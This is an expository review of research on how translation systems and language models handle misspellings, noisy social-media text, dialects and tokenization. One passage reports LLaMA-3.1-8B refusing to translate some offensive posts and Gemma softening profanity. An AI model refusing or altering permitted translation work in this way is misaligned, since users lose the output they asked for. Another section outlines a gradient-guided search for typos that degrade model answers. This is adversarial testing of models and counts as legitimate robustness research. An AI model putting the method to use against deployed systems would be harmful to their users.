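Belinkov and Bisk tested three neural systems that read words in different ways. Char2char reads and writes one character at a time. Nematus, a toolkit behind several top entries in translation competitions, splits words into frequent pieces. CharCNN builds a representation of each whole word from short patterns of letters. All three had some access to a word's spelling, which helps a system translate rare words and new word forms.

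The test material was transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, with English reference translations. The researchers used ready-made versions of char2char and Nematus for German and Czech, and trained charCNN on TED talks in all three languages. They then altered the source text with the four programs and the lists of real mistakes described earlier, and left the references alone. Swaps ("nosie") and middle scrambles ("nisoe") changed words of four or more letters, while full scrambles ("iones") and keyboard errors ("noide") changed words of any length. The lists of natural errors covered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. These are the BLEU scores for four of the five alterations:

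| Source language and system | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
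| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Swapped letters cut Nematus's score on German by 90%, and keyboard errors cut it by 98%. Scrambling the middle letters of words was about as harmful as swapping letters, and lowered the French system's score to 9.71. Scrambling all the letters in words brought scores close to zero, which is less surprising because most people would struggle with such text too. Natural errors in German text also lowered Google Translate's score, from 38.7 to 18.6.

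These are very high levels of noise. Hardly anyone misspells every long word in a talk, and the students in Rayner and colleagues' reading experiment saw swapped letters in only about 40% of words. However, Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered German words and found that even small amounts of noise substantially reduced translation quality for Nematus and char2char.

A native German speaker correctly translated a German version of the scrambled Cambridge passage without having seen it before. Char2char produced "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated part of it, while Nematus copied most of the scrambled German words into its English output. The comparison shows that the meaning was recoverable, but it involved only one person and one passage, and the original English passage is unusually easy to read. It does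 not show how well a human translator would handle text with a keyboard error in every word.

### How people's errors differ from a program's

The scores in the table don't show whether natural errors or keyboard errors do more harm per word. Natural errors appear milder, but they affected about half of the words at most, while the keyboard program altered every word.

Belinkov and Bisk examined about forty of the German errors by hand. About 34% were spelled the way the word sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" (nevertheless) and "Tud" for "Tut" (does). Another 32% were missing a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" (to experience) and "Babysiter" for "Babysitter". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and extra letters. These percentages are rough, because one error in a sample of forty makes up 2.5 percentage points. Part of the German material also came from language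 learners, who may spell by ear more often than native speakers.

None of the four programs drops letters or produces phonetic misspellings. Testing a system only with swapped letters and wrong keys would therefore miss about two thirds of the errors in this sample. Systems trained only on synthetic noise still translated natural errors badly.

Even the natural errors were somewhat artificial, because the researchers inserted them one word at a time into polished talks. People who write carelessly online also use slang, skip punctuation and switch languages mid-sentence.

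### Reddit comments and the WMT robustness tasks

Paul Michel and Graham Neubig built *MTNT* (2018), a test set for the translation of noisy text, from English, French and Japanese comments on Reddit. They kept comments that contained unknown words or wording to which a language model assigned low probability. Professional translators supplied the reference translations. The corpus has fewer systematic spelling errors than Belinkov and Bisk's test sets but a wider range of other difficulties, including emojis and profanity.

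WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions, used MTNT for its first robustness task in 2019, which covered translation between English and either French or Japanese, in both directions. A second robustness task followed in 2020. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) gives examples of what the systems had to handle, including misspellings ("recieve"), grammatical errors ("a tons of"), internet slang ("smh", or "shaking my head") and mixed languages ("This is so kawaii"). *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019), which describes one of the entries, adds the names of people in the news, Reddit's formatting symbols and Reddit jargon such as "TIL" ("today I learned").

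The MTNT corpus contains few misspellings. Michel and Neubig estimated that 2.18% of the English words in one part of it were misspelled. A system that mistranslates "TIL" may not have seen it in training, so it is unclear from a poor MTNT score how much of the trouble comes from spelling and how much from unfamiliar vocabulary or subjects.

### The improvement by 2024

The belief that neural translation breaks down on noisy text lasted for years and inspired many special training methods and designs. Peters and Martins (2024) checked whether it still held in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* They compared four kinds of model:

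- OPUS, a family of small conventional systems, each trained on a single language pair, with 74 to 235 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns)
- NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages with 3.3 billion parameters
- Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation
- GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, whose size is unknown

The researchers took sentences from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set of edited text, and damaged between 10% and 100% of the words. Each damaged word had two neighbouring letters swapped, one letter missing, one letter doubled, or one letter replaced with a neighbour on the keyboard. For Korean, they first broke the written syllables into individual keystrokes. They scored the translations with COMET, using the clean source sentence as its source input.

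To express robustness as one number, they defined the COMET-slope. Let C(p) be a model's COMET score when a share p of the words is damaged, so that C(0) is its score on clean text. They fitted the straight line

C(p) − C(0) ≈ βp,

and β is the COMET-slope. A slope of zero means that the errors make no difference, and a slope of −50 means that the model would lose about 50 points if every word had an error. Because the line starts from each model's own clean score, a model gets no credit for being good to begin with.

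For English to German, the results were:

| Model | COMET, clean text | Slope, swap | Slope, missing letter | Slope, doubled letter | Slope, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

If one word in ten contains a swap, these slopes imply a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. A straight line only approximates the real curve, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Better general translation quality can't explain the difference either, since the models were less than four points apart on clean text.

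GPT-3.5's advantage was smaller in Korean. For Korean-to-English translation, its slope for swaps was −20.89, only slightly better than NLLB's −22.89. Anyone who claims that a model "handles typos" should therefore say which language they mean.

Translation errors can also be hard to notice. Using GPT-2 to estimate fluency, Peters and Martins found that English translations by NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as the number of swaps in the French text increased. Nematus's half-German output in 2018 was plainly broken, but a reader who doesn't know French has no such warning when a fluent English sentence is wrong.

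### Size and number of languages

OPUS was by far the smallest of the models whose size is known and the only one limited to two languages. To test whether either difference explained its weakness, Peters and Martins repeated the English-to-French swap experiment with more models. M2M-1.2B and NLLB-1.3B are both multilingual translation models of almost the same size. NLLB-1.3B declined about as gently as the version with 3.3 billion parameters, but M2M-1.2B declined nearly as much as OPUS. A smaller NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, fell in between. Size may help within one family of models, but it can't account for the difference between M2M and NLLB.

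Training a model to translate into several languages isn't enough to make it robust to misspelling either. In *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) trained a small model on clean TED talks to translate English into four languages. When they altered letters in 10% of the English words, its BLEU score fell from 43.1 to 28.0 for French and from 28.7 to 16.6 for German.

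Peters and Martins did not establish what caused the improvement. None of the open models they tested used a technique designed for noisy input. The training text is one plausible cause, since a model trained on a large part of the web will have been trained on many misspellings, but their experiments did not vary the training data.

### Testing the newer models on social media

Peters and Martins also ran the four models on MTNT. For English to French, OPUS scored 77.51 COMET, NLLB 79.20, Tower 80.65 and GPT-3.5 81.33, the same order as in the swap test. GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 3.8 points here and by only 1.1 on the clean FLORES sentences. The extra 2.7 points could come from better handling of misspellings, but also from better knowledge of slang or of the topics people discuss on Reddit. MTNT has no corrected version of the comments, so these explanations can't be separated.

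MultiLexNorm, a collection of mostly Twitter posts with corrected versions, allows a closer comparison. Annotators had changed 6.9% of the words in the English part. The collection has no reference translations, however, so Peters and Martins relied on a model that estimates the quality of a translation from the source text alone. Let x be the corrected post, y the translation of the corrected post and y′ the translation of the original post. The loss caused by the noise is then

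ΔQE = QE(x, y) − QE(x, y′),

where QE is the estimated quality. For English to German, the loss was 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5.

This test isolates the effect of the nonstandard words, because everything else in the post stays the same. It suggests that synthetic errors make the best model look more robust than it is. At a rate of 6.9%, the slopes for swapped letters predict a loss of about 5 points for OPUS, fairly close to its actual loss, but only 0.3 for GPT-3.5, about a quarter of its actual loss. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different scoring models and the texts differ. GPT-3.5 probably lost more than predicted because people on Twitter shorten and respell words in ways that are harder to undo than one swap.

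In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) found a bias in the same scoring model, COMET-Kiwi, which tended to give lower scores to translations that kept the most informal features of the source. If a system translates a sloppy tweet into equally sloppy German, some of the measured loss in quality may come from preserving the tweet's style.

### What still fails in tests from 2025 and 2026

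Ordinary typing errors still make smaller models perform worse. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors more closely than earlier programs did. It uses the keyboard layout of each language, picks longer words more often, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. The study tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on several tasks, including translation. The models translated misspelled English into other languages more reliably than they translated misspelled text in other languages into English. MulTypo's errors also reduced performance less than random ones did, possibly because the training data contained similar mistakes. Tests with purely random errors may therefore exaggerate the effect of ordinary typing errors.

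*Lius* (2026), which translates Indonesian into Kupang Malay, a small language of eastern Indonesia, shows a similar pattern. In the published examples, the model treated "emudian" as "kemudian" (then), but when the testers deleted whole words, it sometimes inserted unrelated ones. A deletion can remove information needed for a perfect translation, which may then be impossible, but leaving a gap is still better than inventing a word.

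It is often unclear what counts as a correct translation of noisy text that people wrote themselves. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions given to human translators for four test sets of such text. All four asked for corrected spelling and grammar, but they differed on stretched words like "gooooal", capital letters, abbreviations and hashtags. The two most different sets agreed on only 5 of 12 points. These choices can have a large effect on scores. On one set of French tweets, Google's Gemma-2-9B gained up to about 9 COMET points when the prompt included instructions for such features, mostly because it stopped leaving out the usernames at the start of a tweet. Its lower score without the instructions would otherwise have looked like a failure to understand noisy French.

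Other failures in the same study were real. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to translate 3% of the posts in one set, apparently because of offensive content, and 8% when the instructions told it to preserve profanity. Gemma softened vulgar expressions. It also misread "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" (please), as "stopped", which turned a plea to Thomas to leave Nabila into a statement that he had stopped. Instructions about style did not help. Phonetic misspellings like "stoplé" were the most common type of error in Belinkov and Bisk's sample, but programs for inserting typos rarely produce them. The LLaMA and Gemma models both date from 2024.

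Stronger models still have trouble with slang. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts*, tested 22 systems on posts from a Chinese platform, which they had experts translate into Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian. For each slang expression or new coinage, they drew up a list of acceptable translations and checked whether the output contained something close to one of them. These are averages over the five languages, with overall quality measured by XCOMET, a relative of COMET:

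| System | Slang translated acceptably (%) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.70 | 85.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.31 | 85.19 |
| GPT-4o | 64.91 | 85.50 |
| Google Translate | 53.57 | 81.93 |
| NLLB | 23.52 | 65.49 |

GPT-4o has the highest overall score of the five but is almost 13 points behind GPT-5 on slang, so a high overall score doesn't rule out a weakness on slang. GPT-5's lead may be somewhat inflated because the model also proposed many of the acceptable translations, although people removed the bad ones. A correct translation in unexpected words would count as a failure for any system. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4 is a leading model in late 2026, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

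Short comments with a strong tone were even harder to translate. GPT-5's overall quality score dropped to 76.55, and the systems often lost the emotion or informality of the original. As with MTNT, the posts have no plain version for comparison, so the results measure how well systems translate social media, but not how much the informal style lowers translation quality.

Dialect words raise a related problem because they are correct but may not obviously resemble the standard ones. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) measures robustness as the score for translating dialect into English divided by the score for translating standard Japanese. A model that scores 40 BLEU on the standard language and 30 on dialect gets 0.75. Like other measures of relative loss, this ratio can favour a model that was poor to begin with, so it is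 useful only alongside the two scores.

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Le and Luu in which commercial translators performed poorly on expressions from the central region. It also cites a 2026 corpus of more than 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 provinces, whose creators found that converting dialect into standard Vietnamese first improved translation. This improvement suggests that the translation systems handled the dialects less well than the standard language.

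## Typing errors in questions put to language models

A model can often answer a question without understanding every word, so the harm from a typing error depends heavily on which word it affects. Early studies of BERT already showed this, and it helps explain why later studies disagree about whether typing errors still matter.

### From BERT to GPT-4

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) searched each sentence for the single-character edit that would most harm a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment analysis. One such edit per sentence lowered the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. By contrast, CheckList's random letter swaps changed only 5.2% of a BERT model's predictions about tweets. Sun and colleagues (2020) studied accidental errors in *Adv-BERT* and found that errors in informative words did more damage than errors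 elsewhere, and that hitting a wrong key did more damage than adding or dropping a letter.

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters in every word of a sentence and asked language models to restore the original. Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems had scored close to zero on similar text. GPT-4 restored it almost perfectly, reducing the edit distance (the number of single-letter changes needed to recover the original) by 95%. Other models of the time did much worse. However, the instruction to restore the sentence signalled that the text was corrupted, and the models had no other task. When a user mistypes a question, the model gets no such warning and must also answer the question.

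### Errors chosen to do harm

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested models on multi-step reasoning tasks in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. One example question compares the number of novels somebody wrote this year and last year. When "year" was mistyped as "yar" and "has" as "haas", the model mixed up the two years halfway through its working and got the answer wrong.

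Their program looks for typing errors that make the model more likely to refuse. Let Q′ be the altered question and T the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The program tries to minimise

L(Q′) = −log p(T | Q′),

where p is the probability that the model gives reply T. A refusal is a convenient target because it fits any question, while a wrong answer would have to be specified separately for each one. The search has three steps:

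1. Use the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each word influences L, to find the most influential words.
2. Make a batch of candidate questions, each with one random typing error in one of those words. The error can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest L and start again from it, until the question contains the desired number of errors.

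The researchers then checked whether the model still got the right answer. As a comparison, they inserted the same kinds of errors in random places. These are the accuracies, in percent, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems:

| Model | No errors | Four random errors | Four chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
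| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random typing errors made almost no difference to the accuracy of two of the three models, but deliberately chosen errors lowered the accuracy of all three by at least ten points. One chosen error lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy to 38.6%, about the same effect as four random errors, and eight chosen errors lowered it to 19.2%.

The search discards errors in words the model can do without, which is where random errors usually land. The results are therefore close to a worst case, but they show that a few errors in the wrong places can be enough to mislead a model. These places are partly the same for different models. Gan and colleagues gave Vicuna-33B the questions they had altered to mislead Mistral-7B, instead of running a separate search for it. With eight errors, the same questions lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from about 72% to 58%.

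The search does not check whether a person could still understand the question. Some of the typing errors it selected may have damaged a word the reader needs, in which case they did not preserve the question's meaning and a wrong answer was not entirely the model's failure. The models are also old and were poor at arithmetic even without typing errors in the questions.

### Random errors in exam questions

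*LANTERN* measured the effect of random errors on twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its programs typed wrong letters, doubled letters or left letters out in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question. The answer options stayed intact. The clearest results come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. The following table gives the accuracy of six of the models, in percent, when the errors were wrong letters:

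| Model | Parameters | No errors | 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 46.04 | 44.74 | 42.47 | 40.51 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.65 | 65.89 | 61.99 | 58.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 7 billion | 61.75 | 60.95 | 59.42 | 58.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 68.02 | 66.22 | 63.41 | 60.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 53.10 | 51.77 | 49.52 | 47.03 |
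| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 76.91 | 74.55 | 72.48 | 70.08 |

All twelve models lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points when one word in ten contained an error. With errors in every second word, most lost only five to seven points. Doubled letters did the least harm, as they did in translation. At the highest error rate, Phi-4 lost 2.4 points with doubled letters, 6.4 with missing letters and 6.8 with wrong letters.

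Results on the other benchmarks are harder to interpret. Typing errors had no consistent effect on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four options. Most of the models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. On MUSR, which asks questions about long stories, Phi-4's score fell from 50.1% to 40.3%, but the scores of several smaller models hardly changed.

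On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, two small Gemma models scored much higher when the questions contained errors. Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% without errors and 22.2% when a tenth of the words had errors. *LANTERN* interprets this as robustness, but it is more likely that something went wrong in the run without errors, because 7.4% is worse than guessing. On the ordinary MMLU questions, the same model lost five points at the highest error rate, much like the other models.

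Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors, and found that the effect of errors differed greatly between tasks. With errors in 10% of the words, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45. In arithmetic, their accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% when the error rate reached 70%. The program never altered numbers, whether written as digits or as words, so unreadable quantities did not cause the drop in arithmetic.

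MulTypo's errors look fairly realistic. Human judges considered 10 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout. In Arabic, MulTypo was no better than the simpler program.

Zhao and colleagues also suspect that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models more sensitive to typing errors. *LANTERN*'s MMLU scores are inconclusive on this point. At the highest error rate, the tuned model lost more points than the untuned one in two of the four pairs tested and fewer in the other two.

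### Korean and Japanese typing

On an English keyboard, one wrong key normally puts one wrong letter on the screen, and most tests of typing errors assume this. In Korean and Japanese, software combines or converts keystrokes before they become text, so one wrong key can have quite different results.

Korean letters, called jamo, are grouped into blocks that each represent a syllable. The word for a cold, 감기 (*gamgi*), has two blocks, and the first contains the letters for *g*, *a* and *m*. If the typist misses the *m*, the result is 가기 (*gagi*), which is well formed but means something else. If the typist presses the keys in the wrong order, the block may split into separate letters, as in ㄱㅁㅏ기. A program that only adds, removes or swaps whole characters would not produce either error realistically.

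Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied five types of error to 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations. Each type affected between 5% and 25% of the syllables or, for missing spaces, of the spaces. They tested four models with 2.4 to about 8 billion parameters, which scored between 41.9% and 50.5% without errors. To check that the error types were realistic, they also sorted a corpus of real Korean input errors into the same five categories. The table compares the average loss of accuracy, over all models and error rates, with how common each type was among real keyboard errors:

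| Type of error | Average loss (points) | Share of real keyboard errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the wrong order | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Final consonant of a syllable missing | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| Neighbouring key | 3.3 | 39.5 |
| Letter typed twice | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| Space missing | 0.2 | 43.5 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several categories. A simple average over the five types overstates the effect on Korean users, because the most harmful type is the rarest and the most common is almost harmless. The error rates were also high. The researchers damaged 15% of the syllables on average, and a larger share of the words, since most Korean words have more than one syllable. In the worst case, one model lost ten points when a quarter of the syllables had letters in the wrong order.

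Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Latin letters. A program called an input method editor converts the sounds into Japanese characters, including kanji, which stand for meanings as well as sounds. For example, *sanka* becomes 参加, "participation". If the typist swaps two letters and enters *sanak*, the program may convert the first part into unrelated kanji and leave the *k* at the end. The result, 三亜k, is meaningless and contains no character of the intended word. The program can also choose the wrong word when two sound alike, such as "participation" and "oxidation", which are both *sanka*.

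Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, reproduced typing errors by converting Japanese questions into Latin letters, introducing mistakes and converting the text back. They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture, with errors in about 10% of the words or characters that each type of error could affect. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% without errors to 56.2% when two letters were swapped before the conversion back, and to 54.2% when one letter was replaced.

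Replacing words with others that sound the same lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. In one question, "currently" (現在) became "original sin" (原罪), both pronounced *genzai*, and a model still correctly named the game console with an eight-button controller. The rest of the question made it clear what the user wanted. The loss may also have been small because the researchers replaced only words from a prepared list, so questions without any of these words did not change. Typing English words in Japanese mode made no difference to average accuracy, but that test had the same limitation.

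These losses are larger than those of most English-language models in *LANTERN* at a similar error rate, which suggests that results from English tests can't be assumed to hold for Japanese. The questions and models differ, so the comparison does not prove that Japanese typing errors harm a model's performance more than English ones.

### Do larger models cope better?

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined a new kind of model that receives a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Companies use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. Delaunay put typing errors into 20% of the longer content words, leaving words such as "not" unchanged, and counted how many of 450 answers changed. The inputs were invented notes about emergency patients and sentence pairs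 from two collections. For each pair, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no errors (%) | Loss (points) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 billion | 77.6 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 73.6 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| d1 | 3 billion | 92.4 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| Tev1 | 4 billion | 94.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Nimble | 9 billion | 95.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
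| Clef-Flash | 9 billion | 91.3 | 7.8 | 10.4 |

Delaunay concludes that robustness to typing errors "improves steadily with scale", which is true of the two Tev1 models and Nimble, all based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But Clef-Flash, also based on Qwen3.5, did worse than both the smaller Tev1-4B and Laya, the smallest model of all. The form of the answer also made a difference. The ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters changed 10.7% of its answers when it had to reply with a single letter and 14.9% when it had to write out probabilities and reasons.

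The task mattered more than any of these other factors. Typing errors changed 28% of the smaller Tev1 model's answers on one collection of sentence pairs, designed to catch models that rely on superficial similarities, but only 3% of its answers about patients. The patient notes usually contained several signs of how urgent the case was, so the model could miss one and still give the same answer.

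*LANTERN*, by contrast, found no clear relation between size and robustness. Its models come from four companies and several generations, whereas most of Delaunay's share a common basis. Its questions mainly test knowledge, and it measured the loss of accuracy instead of counting changed answers. That loss is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, because a weak model has fewer correct answers to lose. A fairer measure is the share of the score above guessing that disappears,

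r = (a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − g),

where a₀ is the accuracy without errors, a₁ the accuracy with errors and g the accuracy of guessing, here 25%. With errors in half the words of the MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost fewer points than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5.5 compared with 7.1. But r is 26% for the smaller model and only 17% for the larger one. It is 24% for Phi-3.5-mini and 13% for Phi-4. Yet Gemma-7B, with 9%, did better than Phi-4 at half the size, and Llama-2-13B lost 22%.

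The Japanese results partly fit this pattern. When letters were replaced, r was 21%, 17% and 13% for the three Sarashina models, which have 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters respectively. However, the smallest model lost only eight questions, and r did not fall steadily with size when letters were swapped. In Korean, the larger of two LG models lost about the same share as the smaller one for most types of error, and a larger share when letters were in the wrong order.

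Zhao and colleagues report that the small, medium and large Gemma models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7%. If these are shares of the models' scores (21.5, 48.5 and 59.1), each model lost between two and three points, and the larger models appear more robust mainly because their scores were higher.

Within a model family, larger models are therefore often, but not always, more robust to typing errors. Other differences between models can easily matter more than size, as they do in translation. These studies provide little evidence about models far larger than 27 billion parameters, because almost all the models tested are smaller than that.

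### Reasoning models and the newest systems

The Japanese study included OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of it adapted to Japanese. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 70.8% to 64.3% when letters changed places and to 61.5% when they were replaced. Both losses are larger than the average for the eleven models, although reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer and might be expected to notice and correct typing errors.

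This is weak evidence against reasoning, because Mibayashi and Ohshima limited the reasoning models to 1,024 tokens per reply. A garbled question may take longer to work through, so a model may reach the limit before it answers. In Delaunay's audit, a small reasoning model with twice that limit ran out of tokens on 39% to 48% of the inputs in three tasks, even without typing errors.

Lee and Lee also tested two much larger systems on their Korean questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B. Errors inside syllables again lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, so the problem persists in models of that size. However, Flash-Lite is a light version built for speed, and neither system is among the best of late 2026. In English, the reasoning model o4-mini handled misspelled arithmetic problems well in Golsefid's tests.

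No one appears to have published results on typing errors, whether random or chosen to lower accuracy, for the leading models of late 2026. Random errors at everyday rates lower the scores of most of the small models by only a few points, so they probably have little effect on the leading ones, at least in English. There is no comparable basis for guessing the effect of chosen errors, because the models that Gan and colleagues tested are several generations old.

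## Why misspellings disrupt language models

Misspelling a word changes the tokens a model receives. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, so common words end up as single tokens. The tokenizer applies the same joins to new text in the same order, and a wrong letter can block the joins that would have produced the word.

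Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "development", which is one token when spelled correctly:

| Text | Error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| development | None | development |
| develpoment | Two letters swapped | de, vel, p, oment |
| develoment | Letter missing | de, vel, oment |
| develfopment | Letter added | dev, elf, op, ment |

The word "development" is a single token, but the misspelling "develoment" becomes three tokens, "de", "vel" and "oment". Each token has its own list of numbers, learned in training, and nothing in the model's design connects the list for "development" with the lists for those three pieces.

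### Token counts and damage

Peters and Martins counted the average number of tokens per English word for their four translation systems:

| System | No errors | Keyboard errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 0.99 |

The misspellings roughly doubled the token count for both OPUS and GPT-3.5, but OPUS lost about nine times as much translation quality from English to French. OPUS's tokenizer breaks misspelled words into more pieces, which may explain part of the difference. However, NLLB gained fewer tokens than GPT-3.5 and still lost three times as much quality, so splitting words into more tokens can't be the only cause.

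Tower's tokenizer cuts even correctly spelled Korean into small pieces, 6.37 per word on average, so many of those pieces stay the same when a word is misspelled. When every word had swapped letters, the overlap (F1 score) between the original and altered tokens was 50.0 for Tower and 27.6 for NLLB. Tower still lost slightly more quality than NLLB when it translated Korean with swapped letters into English.

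Belinkov and Bisk tested char2char in 2017, a translation system that reads individual characters and so has no multi-letter tokens for a misspelling to break up. Swapping two adjacent letters only reversed two of its input symbols, but swaps throughout the text still ruined its translations. Evidently, even a small change to the input can disrupt a system that hasn't learned to ignore it.

### Correct spelling in unusual pieces

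A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens. To study the effect of the tokens alone, researchers leave the text as it is and split it differently, for instance by giving the model "c" and "at" instead of "cat". The tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so the model has not been trained on these other splits.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried this with three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the average share of the original score that each model kept, in percent:

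| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Splitting alone considerably lowers some models' accuracy. Random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU by 11.6 points, more than the 7.1 points it lost in *LANTERN* when half the words in each question contained a wrong letter. The comparison is rough because random splitting affects nearly every word.

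The harm also depends on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that unusual splits do more damage in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces. GPT-3.5's tokenizer uses an average of 4.17 tokens for a correctly spelled Korean word, which might help explain why the model handled swapped letters so much worse in Korean than in English.

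Zheng and colleagues suspect that models mistake correctly spelled words for misspellings when the words are split into unusual pieces. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat more than 90% of words split this way. The researchers then showed it one such word and a real misspelling, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 48.2% of the time before instruction tuning and 55.8% after, about as often as guessing would. A model that is bad at spotting misspellings would get similar results, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

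### How models put words back together

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. Researchers can inspect the numbers between layers, or change them and see how this affects the output.

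Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 internally reconstructs words that have been split into pieces. They randomly split single-token words into two to five pieces. At each of the model's 32 layers, they then compared the vector for the last piece with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. For 93.2% of the words, the closest match in at least one layer was the original word. The figure was 66% when a typing error caused the split. The model therefore recovered most misspelled words, but less reliably than correctly spelled words that had been split.

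A match shows that the numbers contain the word, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. Deleting the feed-forward updates that matched the country's name lowered this to 41%, while deleting the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%. The recovered name evidently helped the model find the capital.

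Language models find it much harder to recognize a word from some splits than from others. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) gave Llama 2 the word "advanced" split in two ways. After "ad" and "vanced", it predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

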